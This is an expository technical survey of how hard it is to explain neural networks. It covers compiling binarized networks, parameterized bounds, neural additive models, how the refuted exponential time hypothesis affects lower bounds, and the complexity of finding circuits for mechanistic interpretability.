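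The algorithm works backwards from the output. A layer of w binarized neurons has at most 2ʷ output patterns, so the algorithm can list the network's answer for each pattern of the last hidden layer. It then does the same for the layer before, by running each of that layer's patterns through one layer and looking up the result. When it reaches the first hidden layer, a table with at most 2ʷ rows has replaced all the later layers.

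The first hidden layer needs different treatment because it takes the network's n inputs directly, and these have 2ⁿ possible settings. But a binarized neuron outputs 1 when at least R of its inputs have the value that favours 1, so the program can read the inputs one at a time and keep only a count of favourable values for each neuron. It can stop counting for a neuron once its count reaches R.

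One example is a network with two hidden neurons. The first outputs 1 when at least two of A, B, C and D are 1. The second outputs 1 when at least two of A, B, ¬C and ¬D are 1. The network outputs 1 when both hidden neurons output 1. Each input setting gives a pair of counts, which are the number of 1s among each neuron's four terms. The table shows the pairs that can occur and the number of settings that lead to each.

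| Inputs read | Pairs of counts, with the number of settings |
|---|---|
| none | (0,0): 1 |
| A | (0,0): 1; (1,1): 1 |
| A, B | (0,0): 1; (1,1): 2; (2,2): 1 |
| A, B, C | (0,1): 1; (1,0): 1; (1,2): 2; (2,1): 2; (2,2): 2 |
| A, B, C, D | (0,2): 1; (1,1): 2; (2,0): 1; (1,2): 2; (2,1): 2; (2,2): 8 |

Only the pair (2,2) makes both neurons output 1, so the network outputs 1 on eight of its sixteen settings. There are at most nine pairs, even with a thousand inputs.

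This is the table used to compile a single neuron with small weights, except that it keeps a separate count for each neuron. Its entries can serve as the nodes of an OBDD, which therefore has at most n(R + 1)ʷ nodes, where R is now the largest threshold in the first layer. Every query that is fast on an OBDD, including minimum change and sufficient reasons, is then also fast for the network.

The bound depends only on the first hidden layer. If that layer is narrow, a program can run the rest of the network, however wide, on each of the 2ʷ patterns. A narrow later layer doesn't help in the same way, since the clause networks that encode SAT have a wide first layer followed by a single neuron.

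Marzouk and colleagues give a compilation time of Rʷ times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. Since R can be as large as the number of inputs, this bound places the problem only in XP when width is the sole parameter. With 784 inputs, three neurons can produce about 480 million combinations of counts, and five can produce 3 × 10¹⁴. If R is small as well, the problem is in FPT. With R = 10, three neurons have at most 1,331 combinations and ten have about 26 billion. A hundred neurons with R = 10 could have 10¹⁰⁴, so "narrow" here means much narrower than the networks in common use. The compilation tests of Zhang and colleagues on binarized networks also suggest this.

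Narrowness doesn't make counting tractable if the weights have many digits. Counting the inputs on which a single neuron with a step activation outputs 1 is #P-complete, even though no network is narrower. Marzouk and colleagues' result requires both few neurons and the small set of values that binarization allows.

The algorithm also runs efficiently in parallel. Each input value acts as a matrix that turns the old list of counts into the new one, so the whole sweep is a product of these matrices. Processors can multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously, halving the number of matrices each round, so 784 inputs take ten rounds. Chains of this kind, called tensor trains, can also represent decision trees, tree ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, and linear models that output a number. Computing SHAP scores for all of these takes parallel time that grows only as a power of log n.

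### Short reasons, few inputs and few hidden units

People usually want short explanations, so the explanation's length, k, is a natural parameter. Limiting k doesn't make finding sufficient reasons for networks tractable, because even at k = 0, checking whether the empty reason is sufficient is coNP-complete.

A reason's length can matter when the reason is easy to check, for example when it only has to hold for a fixed set of cases. Suppose a program accepts an applicant who has work experience (W), a first application (F), a passed exam (E) and good grades (G). It has rejected three others: one without W and G, one without W and E, and one without F and G. For each rejected applicant, a reason for the acceptance must include at least one fact that the applicant lacks. W and G together are enough, but one fact is not, because no single fact is missing from all three rejected applicants.

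Finding k facts about an accepted case that together exclude every rejected case is a hitting set problem, in which we look for k items that include at least one from each of several sets. It is W[2]-complete when k is the only parameter, so short reasons aren't enough to make it tractable. But if each rejected case differs from the accepted one in at most d facts, the method for vertex cover works. The program picks a rejected case that the reason doesn't yet exclude and tries adding each of the d facts in turn, which gives at most dᵏ combinations. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider studied this problem in 2023 for cases labelled by a black-box model, and mapped which combinations of parameters make it tractable. The parameters include the length of the reason, the number of cases it covers and the largest difference between cases. In 2024 they and a co-author extended the analysis to decision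 trees, lists and sets of rules, Boolean circuits and ensembles.

For networks with real-valued inputs, the total number of ReLUs is a better parameter. A network with h ReLUs has at most 2ʰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about a million for 20 ReLUs. The usual verification questions can be answered by solving one linear program for each combination, so they are in FPT.

Having few real-valued inputs helps less. With d inputs, a hidden layer of h ReLUs divides the input space into at most roughly hᵈ regions, and the network is linear in each. Checking every region is an XP method. With 100 units, it takes about a million steps for three inputs but 10²⁰ for ten. Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed in their 2025 work on zonotope containment that deciding whether such a network ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard when d is the parameter, so an FPT method is unlikely.

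### One subnetwork for each input

Instead of limiting the size of a network, its designer can limit which inputs interact. A neural additive model has a separate small network fᵢ for each input and adds up their outputs. As a classifier, it outputs 1 when

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ 0.

If the inputs are 0 or 1, each subnetwork has only two outputs, and the model is a step neuron in which input i has the weight fᵢ(1) − fᵢ(0). All the results for single neurons then apply, including the sorting methods for minimum change and shortest reasons. The same methods work when each input has a few possible values, because a program can try every value to find each subnetwork's lowest and highest output.

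*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this advantage largely disappears when inputs can take many values. A ReLU subnetwork with one input can treat the binary digits of a long number as separate yes/no inputs, so even finding its lowest output can be hard.

| Question | Additive, few values per input | Additive, long or real numbers | General network |
|---|---|---|---|
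| Is this a sufficient reason? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a reason with at most k parts? | P | coNP-hard, in Δ2p | Σ2p-complete |
| Can at most k changes alter the output? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this input unused? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give 1? | #P-complete, but pseudo-polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

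Δ2p contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with an NP oracle. Finding a shortest reason for an additive model therefore takes only polynomially many calls to a verifier, even when each call is hard.

Older additive models use splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces, instead of subnetworks. A program can calculate the lowest and highest points of a spline directly, so finding sufficient reasons and computing minimum change take polynomial time even for real-valued inputs. Finding unused inputs is easier with real-valued inputs than with 0/1 inputs. In the 0/1 neuron 3A + 5B + 7C + ½D ≥ 9¼, D never matters, because no selection of 3, 5 and 7 adds up to 9. If the inputs can be anything between 0 and 1, the first three terms can add up to any number from 0 to 15, including 9, so D does matter. Because the possible sums have no gaps, the program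 can compare the ends of two ranges instead of solving a subset-sum problem.

When inputs have limited ranges, an input can be unused even if its curve isn't zero everywhere. With a threshold of 20 in the example, D would be unused despite its weight of ½, because the sum could never exceed 15½. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz state a simpler test that misses such cases, since it counts an input as unused exactly when its curve is zero everywhere. The corrected test still takes polynomial time.

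### Measurements on additive models

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use the additive structure and a verifier to find shortest reasons. As in other tools, the inputs outside the reason may vary only within a small range. For each input, the program calculates how far the total could fall if that input varied.

Suppose the total is 3.0, so the output is 1, and four inputs can lower the total by up to 2.5, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The inputs left free may lower it by at most 3.0 altogether. Fixing only the first input leaves a possible fall of 1.6, so that input alone is a shortest reason. A tool that frees inputs one at a time, starting with the first, frees the first and third, for a possible fall of 2.9, and then can't free either of the others. Its reason consists of the second and fourth inputs. This reason is minimal, because neither input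 can be freed, but not minimum, because the first input alone would be enough.

The verifier narrows the bounds on each fall until the ranges no longer overlap, so it can rank the falls without computing them exactly. Each check takes little compute because it involves only one small subnetwork, and the checks can run in parallel. The program then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked inputs it has to fix. With 24 inputs, this takes about five checks of the full model, compared with 24 for the usual method.

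The table gives averages for three standard datasets. The other two methods drop inputs one at a time, either in their listed order or starting with those the output is least sensitive to.

| Dataset | Shortest reason | Listed order | Sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 inputs, 36 s | 16.6 inputs, 635 s | 16.3 inputs, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 inputs, 133 s | 12.4 inputs, 474 s | 3.8 inputs, 408 s |
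| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 inputs, 318 s | 15.6 inputs, 146 s | 9.5 inputs, 250 s |

On the breast cancer data, the new method was about 18 times faster and its reasons were a quarter as long. On the home loan data, it was the slowest of the three, although its reasons were still much shorter. On the credit data, the sensitivity order already gave reasons close to the shortest length.

People usually interpret these models by plotting each subnetwork's output at sample points. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested this approach by replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The program then took five to seven seconds, but only 31% of its reasons for the credit data and 25% for the home loan data were sufficient. The samples missed narrow dips in the curves, so a model may need a verifier even if people can plot it input by input.

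This structure doesn't let inputs interact. With 0/1 inputs, an additive model can't compute "exclusive or", because no step neuron can. Many practical models therefore add terms for pairs of inputs, but allowing arbitrary pairs makes the problem hard again. The networks that Froese, Grillo and Skutella built from weighted graphs are sums of terms that each depend on two inputs, and deciding whether such a network's output is ever positive is NP-complete.

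### After the exponential time hypothesis

Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh point out in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis* that NP-hardness does not show which super-polynomial running times are possible. An NP-hard problem might take 2ⁿ steps or only 2 to the power √n. Researchers used the exponential time hypothesis about 3-SAT to prove more specific lower bounds, many of which lost their support when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis.

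Fortnow gives the details in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For clauses of any fixed length, OpenAI's algorithm counts a formula's solutions in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The saving grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O set to 1, the exponent is n for 65,536 variables and 0.97n for a million. It reaches n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Anthropic's paper says that its result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search methods in today's SAT solvers.

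The NP-hardness, coNP-hardness and #P-hardness results for neurons and networks are proved by reductions, so they hold whether or not P equals NP. That question is still open, and in December 2026 Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Anthropic's proof in November that VP and VNP differ doesn't settle it. The proof shows that the permanent, a #P-complete function of a matrix, has no small circuits made only of additions and multiplications, but ordinary programs may be more powerful than such circuits.

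The new algorithm also helps little with the problems behind the hardness of single neurons. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for subset sum, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, because translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) does list vertex cover among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms, so the minimum change from the all-zero input of a vertex-cover network can also be found in subexponential time. For dense networks, the obvious translation doesn't help because it needs at least one variable per connection. A layer that joins 784 inputs to 100 neurons has 78,400 connections, and trying all 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs would take fewer steps than the new algorithm.

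Froese, Grillo and colleagues did rely on the hypothesis when they claimed that, for verifying networks with d real-valued inputs, checking all of the roughly hᵈ regions is essentially the best possible method. Their claim rested on a similar bound for clique: under the hypothesis, no algorithm finds a clique of size k in time f(k) · n^o(k), so the exponent has to grow in proportion to k. Without the hypothesis, the exponent might grow more slowly for both problems, perhaps like √k. But nobody has found such an algorithm, and Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a hypothesis can hold even if the hypothesis is false.

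W[1]-hardness results still hold, but there is now less reason to think they rule out FPT methods. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as clique, and the reductions that prove this are unaffected. The conclusion that the problem has no FPT method also requires FPT and W[1] to differ. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* explain that P ≠ NP isn't a strong enough assumption for this, and list the hardness of clique as a separate hypothesis. The exponential time hypothesis used to support that hypothesis, because an FPT method for clique would have given a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which seemed impossible. Such an algorithm now exists, so this argument no longer works. The new algorithm doesn't provide an FPT method for clique, because the reverse implication isn't known to hold.

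*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) examines a version of clique on a k-by-k grid of nodes, where the clique must contain one node from each row. Trying every choice means checking kᵏ combinations, and the old hypothesis implied that no algorithm could substantially reduce the exponent. The new 3-SAT algorithms aren't known to reduce it substantially in general, because the direct translations need too many variables or clauses that are too long. Szeider has proposed keeping the old bound as a separate hypothesis.

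The Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker assumption that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990, could replace the exponential time hypothesis for many purposes, and it is compatible with the new algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is equivalent to saying that for every ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power n^(1−ε). The usual reductions still give lower bounds under this assumption. One turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a clause network of size roughly proportional to s. So if the hypothesis is true, then for any ε above 0, no algorithm running in time 2 to the power s^(1−ε) can decide, for every network of size s, whether it ever outputs 1.

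## Finding the parts inside a network that produce a behaviour

The queries so far concern how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens in between. Many of them look for a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces some behaviour on its own. These circuits are unrelated to the logic-gate circuits in earlier sections. If a small circuit is responsible for a behaviour, researchers can study it instead of the whole network, and perhaps change the behaviour by editing a few neurons.

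In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned this search into a set of exact queries and worked out how hard most of them are for ReLU networks.

### The queries in a network with three hidden neurons

Consider a network with inputs A and B and the hidden neurons

h₁ = relu(A), h₂ = relu(B) and h₃ = relu(B),

which outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≥ 1. Since h₂ and h₃ always cancel out, the output is simply A. To test a circuit, we keep its hidden neurons and remove the others, which means setting their outputs to 0. The inputs and the output neuron always stay.

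| Hidden neurons kept | Outputs 1 when | Same as the network on A = B = 1? | Same on all four inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | A + B − B ≥ 1 | yes | yes |
| h₁, h₂ | A + B ≥ 1 | yes | no |
| h₁, h₃ | A − B ≥ 1 | no | no |
| h₂, h₃ | B − B ≥ 1 | no | no |
| h₁ | A ≥ 1 | yes | yes |
| h₂ | B ≥ 1 | yes | no |
| h₃ | −B ≥ 1 | no | no |
| none | 0 ≥ 1 | no | no |

A circuit is locally sufficient if it gives the same output as the network on one chosen input, and globally sufficient if it does so on every input. When A = B = 1, h₂ alone is locally sufficient, although the network's output doesn't depend on B. Someone who tested only that input could easily mistake h₂ for the explanation.

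The terms "minimal" and "minimum" are each defined for circuits as they are for sufficient reasons. In this example, h₁ is both minimal and minimum. If the output neuron instead computed 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≥ 2, the pair h₂, h₃ would be minimal but not minimum on the input A = B = 1.

Other queries change a few neurons and leave the rest of the network running. The goal in ablation is to find a small set of neurons whose removal, by setting them to 0, changes the output. On A = B = 1, removing either h₁ or h₂ does this. Clamping fixes neurons at a chosen value instead of 0. Patching gives neurons the values they have on a second input, and the goal is to find a small set that makes the network produce the second input's output. Suppose the first input is A = 0, B = 1, with output 0, and the second is A = 1, B = 0, with output 1. Patching either h₁ or h₃ changes the output to 1, even though h₃ carries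 no information about A.

A set of neurons is necessary if every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them. Only hidden neurons should count, because the output neuron is in every circuit and would make the query trivial. In the example, h₁ is necessary by itself for the behaviour on all inputs, but for the single input A = B = 1 the smallest necessary set contains both h₁ and h₂.

### How hard the queries are

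| Query | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Can clamping at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce the second input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
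| Is there a necessary set with at most k neurons? | NP-hard, in Σ2p | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Does the output survive every removal of up to k neurons from a given region? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits have at most k neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |

In the right-hand column, removing or clamping neurons has to change the output on every input, not just on some.

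Adolfi and colleagues prove the first NP-completeness result by a reduction from clique. Their network is like the clique network described earlier, except that the graph's nodes are hidden neurons instead of inputs, and they all copy a single input set to 1. The network still outputs 1 when the edge neurons add up to at least k(k − 1)/2, so a sufficient circuit must keep at least that many edge neurons, along with the node neurons at both ends of each edge. It needs the fewest node neurons, k, when the edges form a clique.

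For example, let k = 3 and take a graph with nodes P, Q, R and S and edges P–Q, P–R, Q–R and R–S. The triangle P, Q, R gives a sufficient circuit with six hidden neurons, three for nodes and three for edges. If we replace Q–R with Q–S, the graph becomes a square. Any three of its edges touch all four nodes, so the smallest sufficient circuit has seven hidden neurons, four for nodes and three for edges.

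Since this network has only one input, its truth table has two rows, and every query about its inputs is trivial. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of ways to choose neurons.

Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs adds a second difficulty, because a program must also check each choice on every input. To prove Σ2p-completeness, Adolfi and colleagues start from a formula that is always true and consists of terms joined by "or", and ask whether k of the terms are enough to keep it always true. In A ∨ ¬A ∨ (B ∧ C), the first two terms are enough. Each term becomes a pair of neurons, so choosing terms amounts to choosing a circuit. A program can efficiently translate the one-input query into a single SAT problem for a solver, but it can't do the same for the all-inputs query unless NP and Σ2p are equal.

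### Limits and approximations that don't help

Adolfi and colleagues reduce the clique problem to finding a sufficient circuit in a network with two hidden layers, one input, one output and weights of 1. The size of the circuit depends only on the clique size k. Finding a sufficient circuit is therefore W[1]-hard even when the parameters include the network's depth, its largest weight and the circuit's size, depth and width. The clamping problem is W[1]-hard with a single hidden layer.

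Trying every subset of neurons works if the network's depth and width are both small, because it then has few neurons. But a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. Testing robustness is more practical, because only the neurons in the chosen region matter. For one input and a region of 20 neurons, a program runs the network at most about a million times.

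Even finding a nearly smallest circuit is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the size of the smallest sufficient circuit, or within any constant factor of the size of the smallest necessary set. For ablation, clamping and patching, approximation within a constant factor is also impossible unless FPT = W[1].

Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that are right on all but a small number of cases of each size. This means a small absolute number rather than a small fraction, and the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so a fast method that fails on one network in a million could still exist.

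### Why removing neurons one at a time can fail

Sufficient reasons stay sufficient as they grow, so dropping values one at a time works for them. Circuits can stop being sufficient when neurons are added. In the example, h₁ alone is globally sufficient but h₁ and h₂ together are not. Removing one hidden neuron at a time from the whole network fails at the first step because each single removal changes the output on some input, although removing h₂ and h₃ together changes nothing. This is why the complexity of finding a minimal circuit is still open, even for one input.

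### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues therefore propose a more modest goal. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. For one input, a program can find such a circuit by binary search:

1. Put the neurons in some order, for example with the apparently least important first.
2. Consider the series of circuits left after removing no neurons, the first neuron, the first two, and so on. The whole network is at one end and succeeds. The empty circuit is at the other end and fails.
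3. Test the circuit halfway along. If it succeeds, continue between it and the failing end. If it fails, continue between it and the succeeding end.
4. Stop when a circuit that succeeds is next to one that fails. Return the one that succeeds, with the neuron that separates the two as the breaking point.

Each test runs the network once, so a network with a million neurons needs about 20 runs. The result depends heavily on the order in step 1, as the three-neuron example shows for A = B = 1.

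| Order of removal | Circuits tested | Circuit returned | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃, h₂, h₁ | h₁ and h₂ (succeeds), h₁ (succeeds) | h₁ | h₁ |
| h₃, h₁, h₂ | h₁ and h₂ (succeeds), h₂ (succeeds) | h₂ | h₂ |
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₂ and h₃ (fails) | all three | h₁ |

All three answers are valid quasi-minimal circuits. The first explains the network, the second is wrong whenever A and B differ, and the third is the whole network. The method guarantees that the circuit gives the right output on the chosen input and that removing the breaking point changes that output. It doesn't limit the number of unnecessary neurons in the circuit.

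A similar polynomial-time search finds quasi-minimal sets for patching. A program can also easily find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another, since it only has to run the network on those inputs and record the values. But such a neuron may have no effect on the output.

The binary search would also work for all inputs, but each test would then have to compare a circuit with the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of this version as open.

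### What this means for the programs people use

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues published a widely used program that goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has a small enough effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP it can't always find the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why such programs often find interesting circuits that still contain unnecessary neurons or fail on new inputs.

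This is plausible, but the hardness results don't establish it. They show only that every fast method must fail on some networks, and the networks in the proofs encode graphs. A program can also do badly on an easy network. For example, removing neurons one at a time can do badly on a network with just three hidden neurons. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Redundancy is one such structure. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a program is more likely to find one, but it is then unclear which circuit is the explanation.

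The results do not rule out methods that are slow, that work only on some kinds of network, or that often do well without guaranteeing a circuit close to the smallest size. Most programs are fast but lack this guarantee. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a program whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This does not limit how much larger its circuits can be than the smallest one.

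### Circuits checked by a verifier

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a slower method that removes components one at a time and checks each removal with a neural network verifier. The remaining circuit's output scores must stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's for every input in a small region around the given images. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the network, give both the same input and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs.

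They compared this with the usual approach of testing each removal on sample inputs. For each dataset, they found 100 circuits with each method. The circuits' components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Data | Sampling: components | Sampling: circuits that hold in the whole region | Verifier: components | Verifier: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
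| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits hold throughout the region, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in the region.

Setting the removed neurons to 0 is a somewhat arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits by letting those neurons take any values they could have on inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the removed neurons to 0 or to their average values passed this test. Finding a circuit that was certain to pass took between 3 and 90 minutes.

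The test can also keep the one-at-a-time method from stopping while the circuit still contains unnecessary neurons. If a circuit has to work whatever values the neurons outside it take, adding a neuron to it leaves fewer cases to cover. A sufficient circuit therefore stays sufficient as it grows, and a single pass of removals gives a minimal one.

This works only if we allow every combination of the neurons' individual values. In the three-neuron network, h₂ and h₃ are always equal, but we would have to allow h₂ = 0 with h₃ = 1. The circuit h₁ then fails on A = 1, because the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Every other circuit smaller than the whole network fails too. The stricter test therefore guarantees a minimal circuit but rejects the one that best explains this network. Neurons in real networks usually depend on each other too, so the same could happen there.

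To find the smallest circuit under this test, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components such that a circuit fails if it lacks all of them. Every sufficient circuit must therefore contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest sufficient circuit. Listing every blocking set is usually infeasible, so their program lists only those with up to three components and uses a solver to find the smallest set that includes a member of each. No sufficient circuit can be smaller than this set. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time method was the same size, which proves that it was the smallest.

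Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Circuits that don't depend on a few examples

Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few examples can change the circuit they find. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this problem with a program that can run any circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time on a random selection of the examples, and keeps only the components that the method chooses almost every time. Because the program reuses calculations, this takes only about 2.4 times as long as running the method once.

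If the program deletes each example with probability p and requires a component to appear with probability above τ, the kept components stay the same under any r changes to the examples, where r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Each change adds, removes or replaces one example. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a limit of 1.17 changes, so the guarantee covers only one. With larger sets of examples, it covered up to 59 changes.

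This method doesn't need a verifier, so it works on much larger networks, such as GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. On a task where the model works out who receives something in a sentence, the certified circuit used 13% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary method. Both circuits gave the right answer every time.

The guarantee covers only whether the circuit stays the same, not whether it reproduces the network's behaviour, which makes the image results hard to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, ResNet-101 classified 7% of images correctly, while its certified circuits scored 94%. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. A circuit sufficient in the sense of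 Adolfi and colleagues would have repeated the network's mistakes and also scored 7%.
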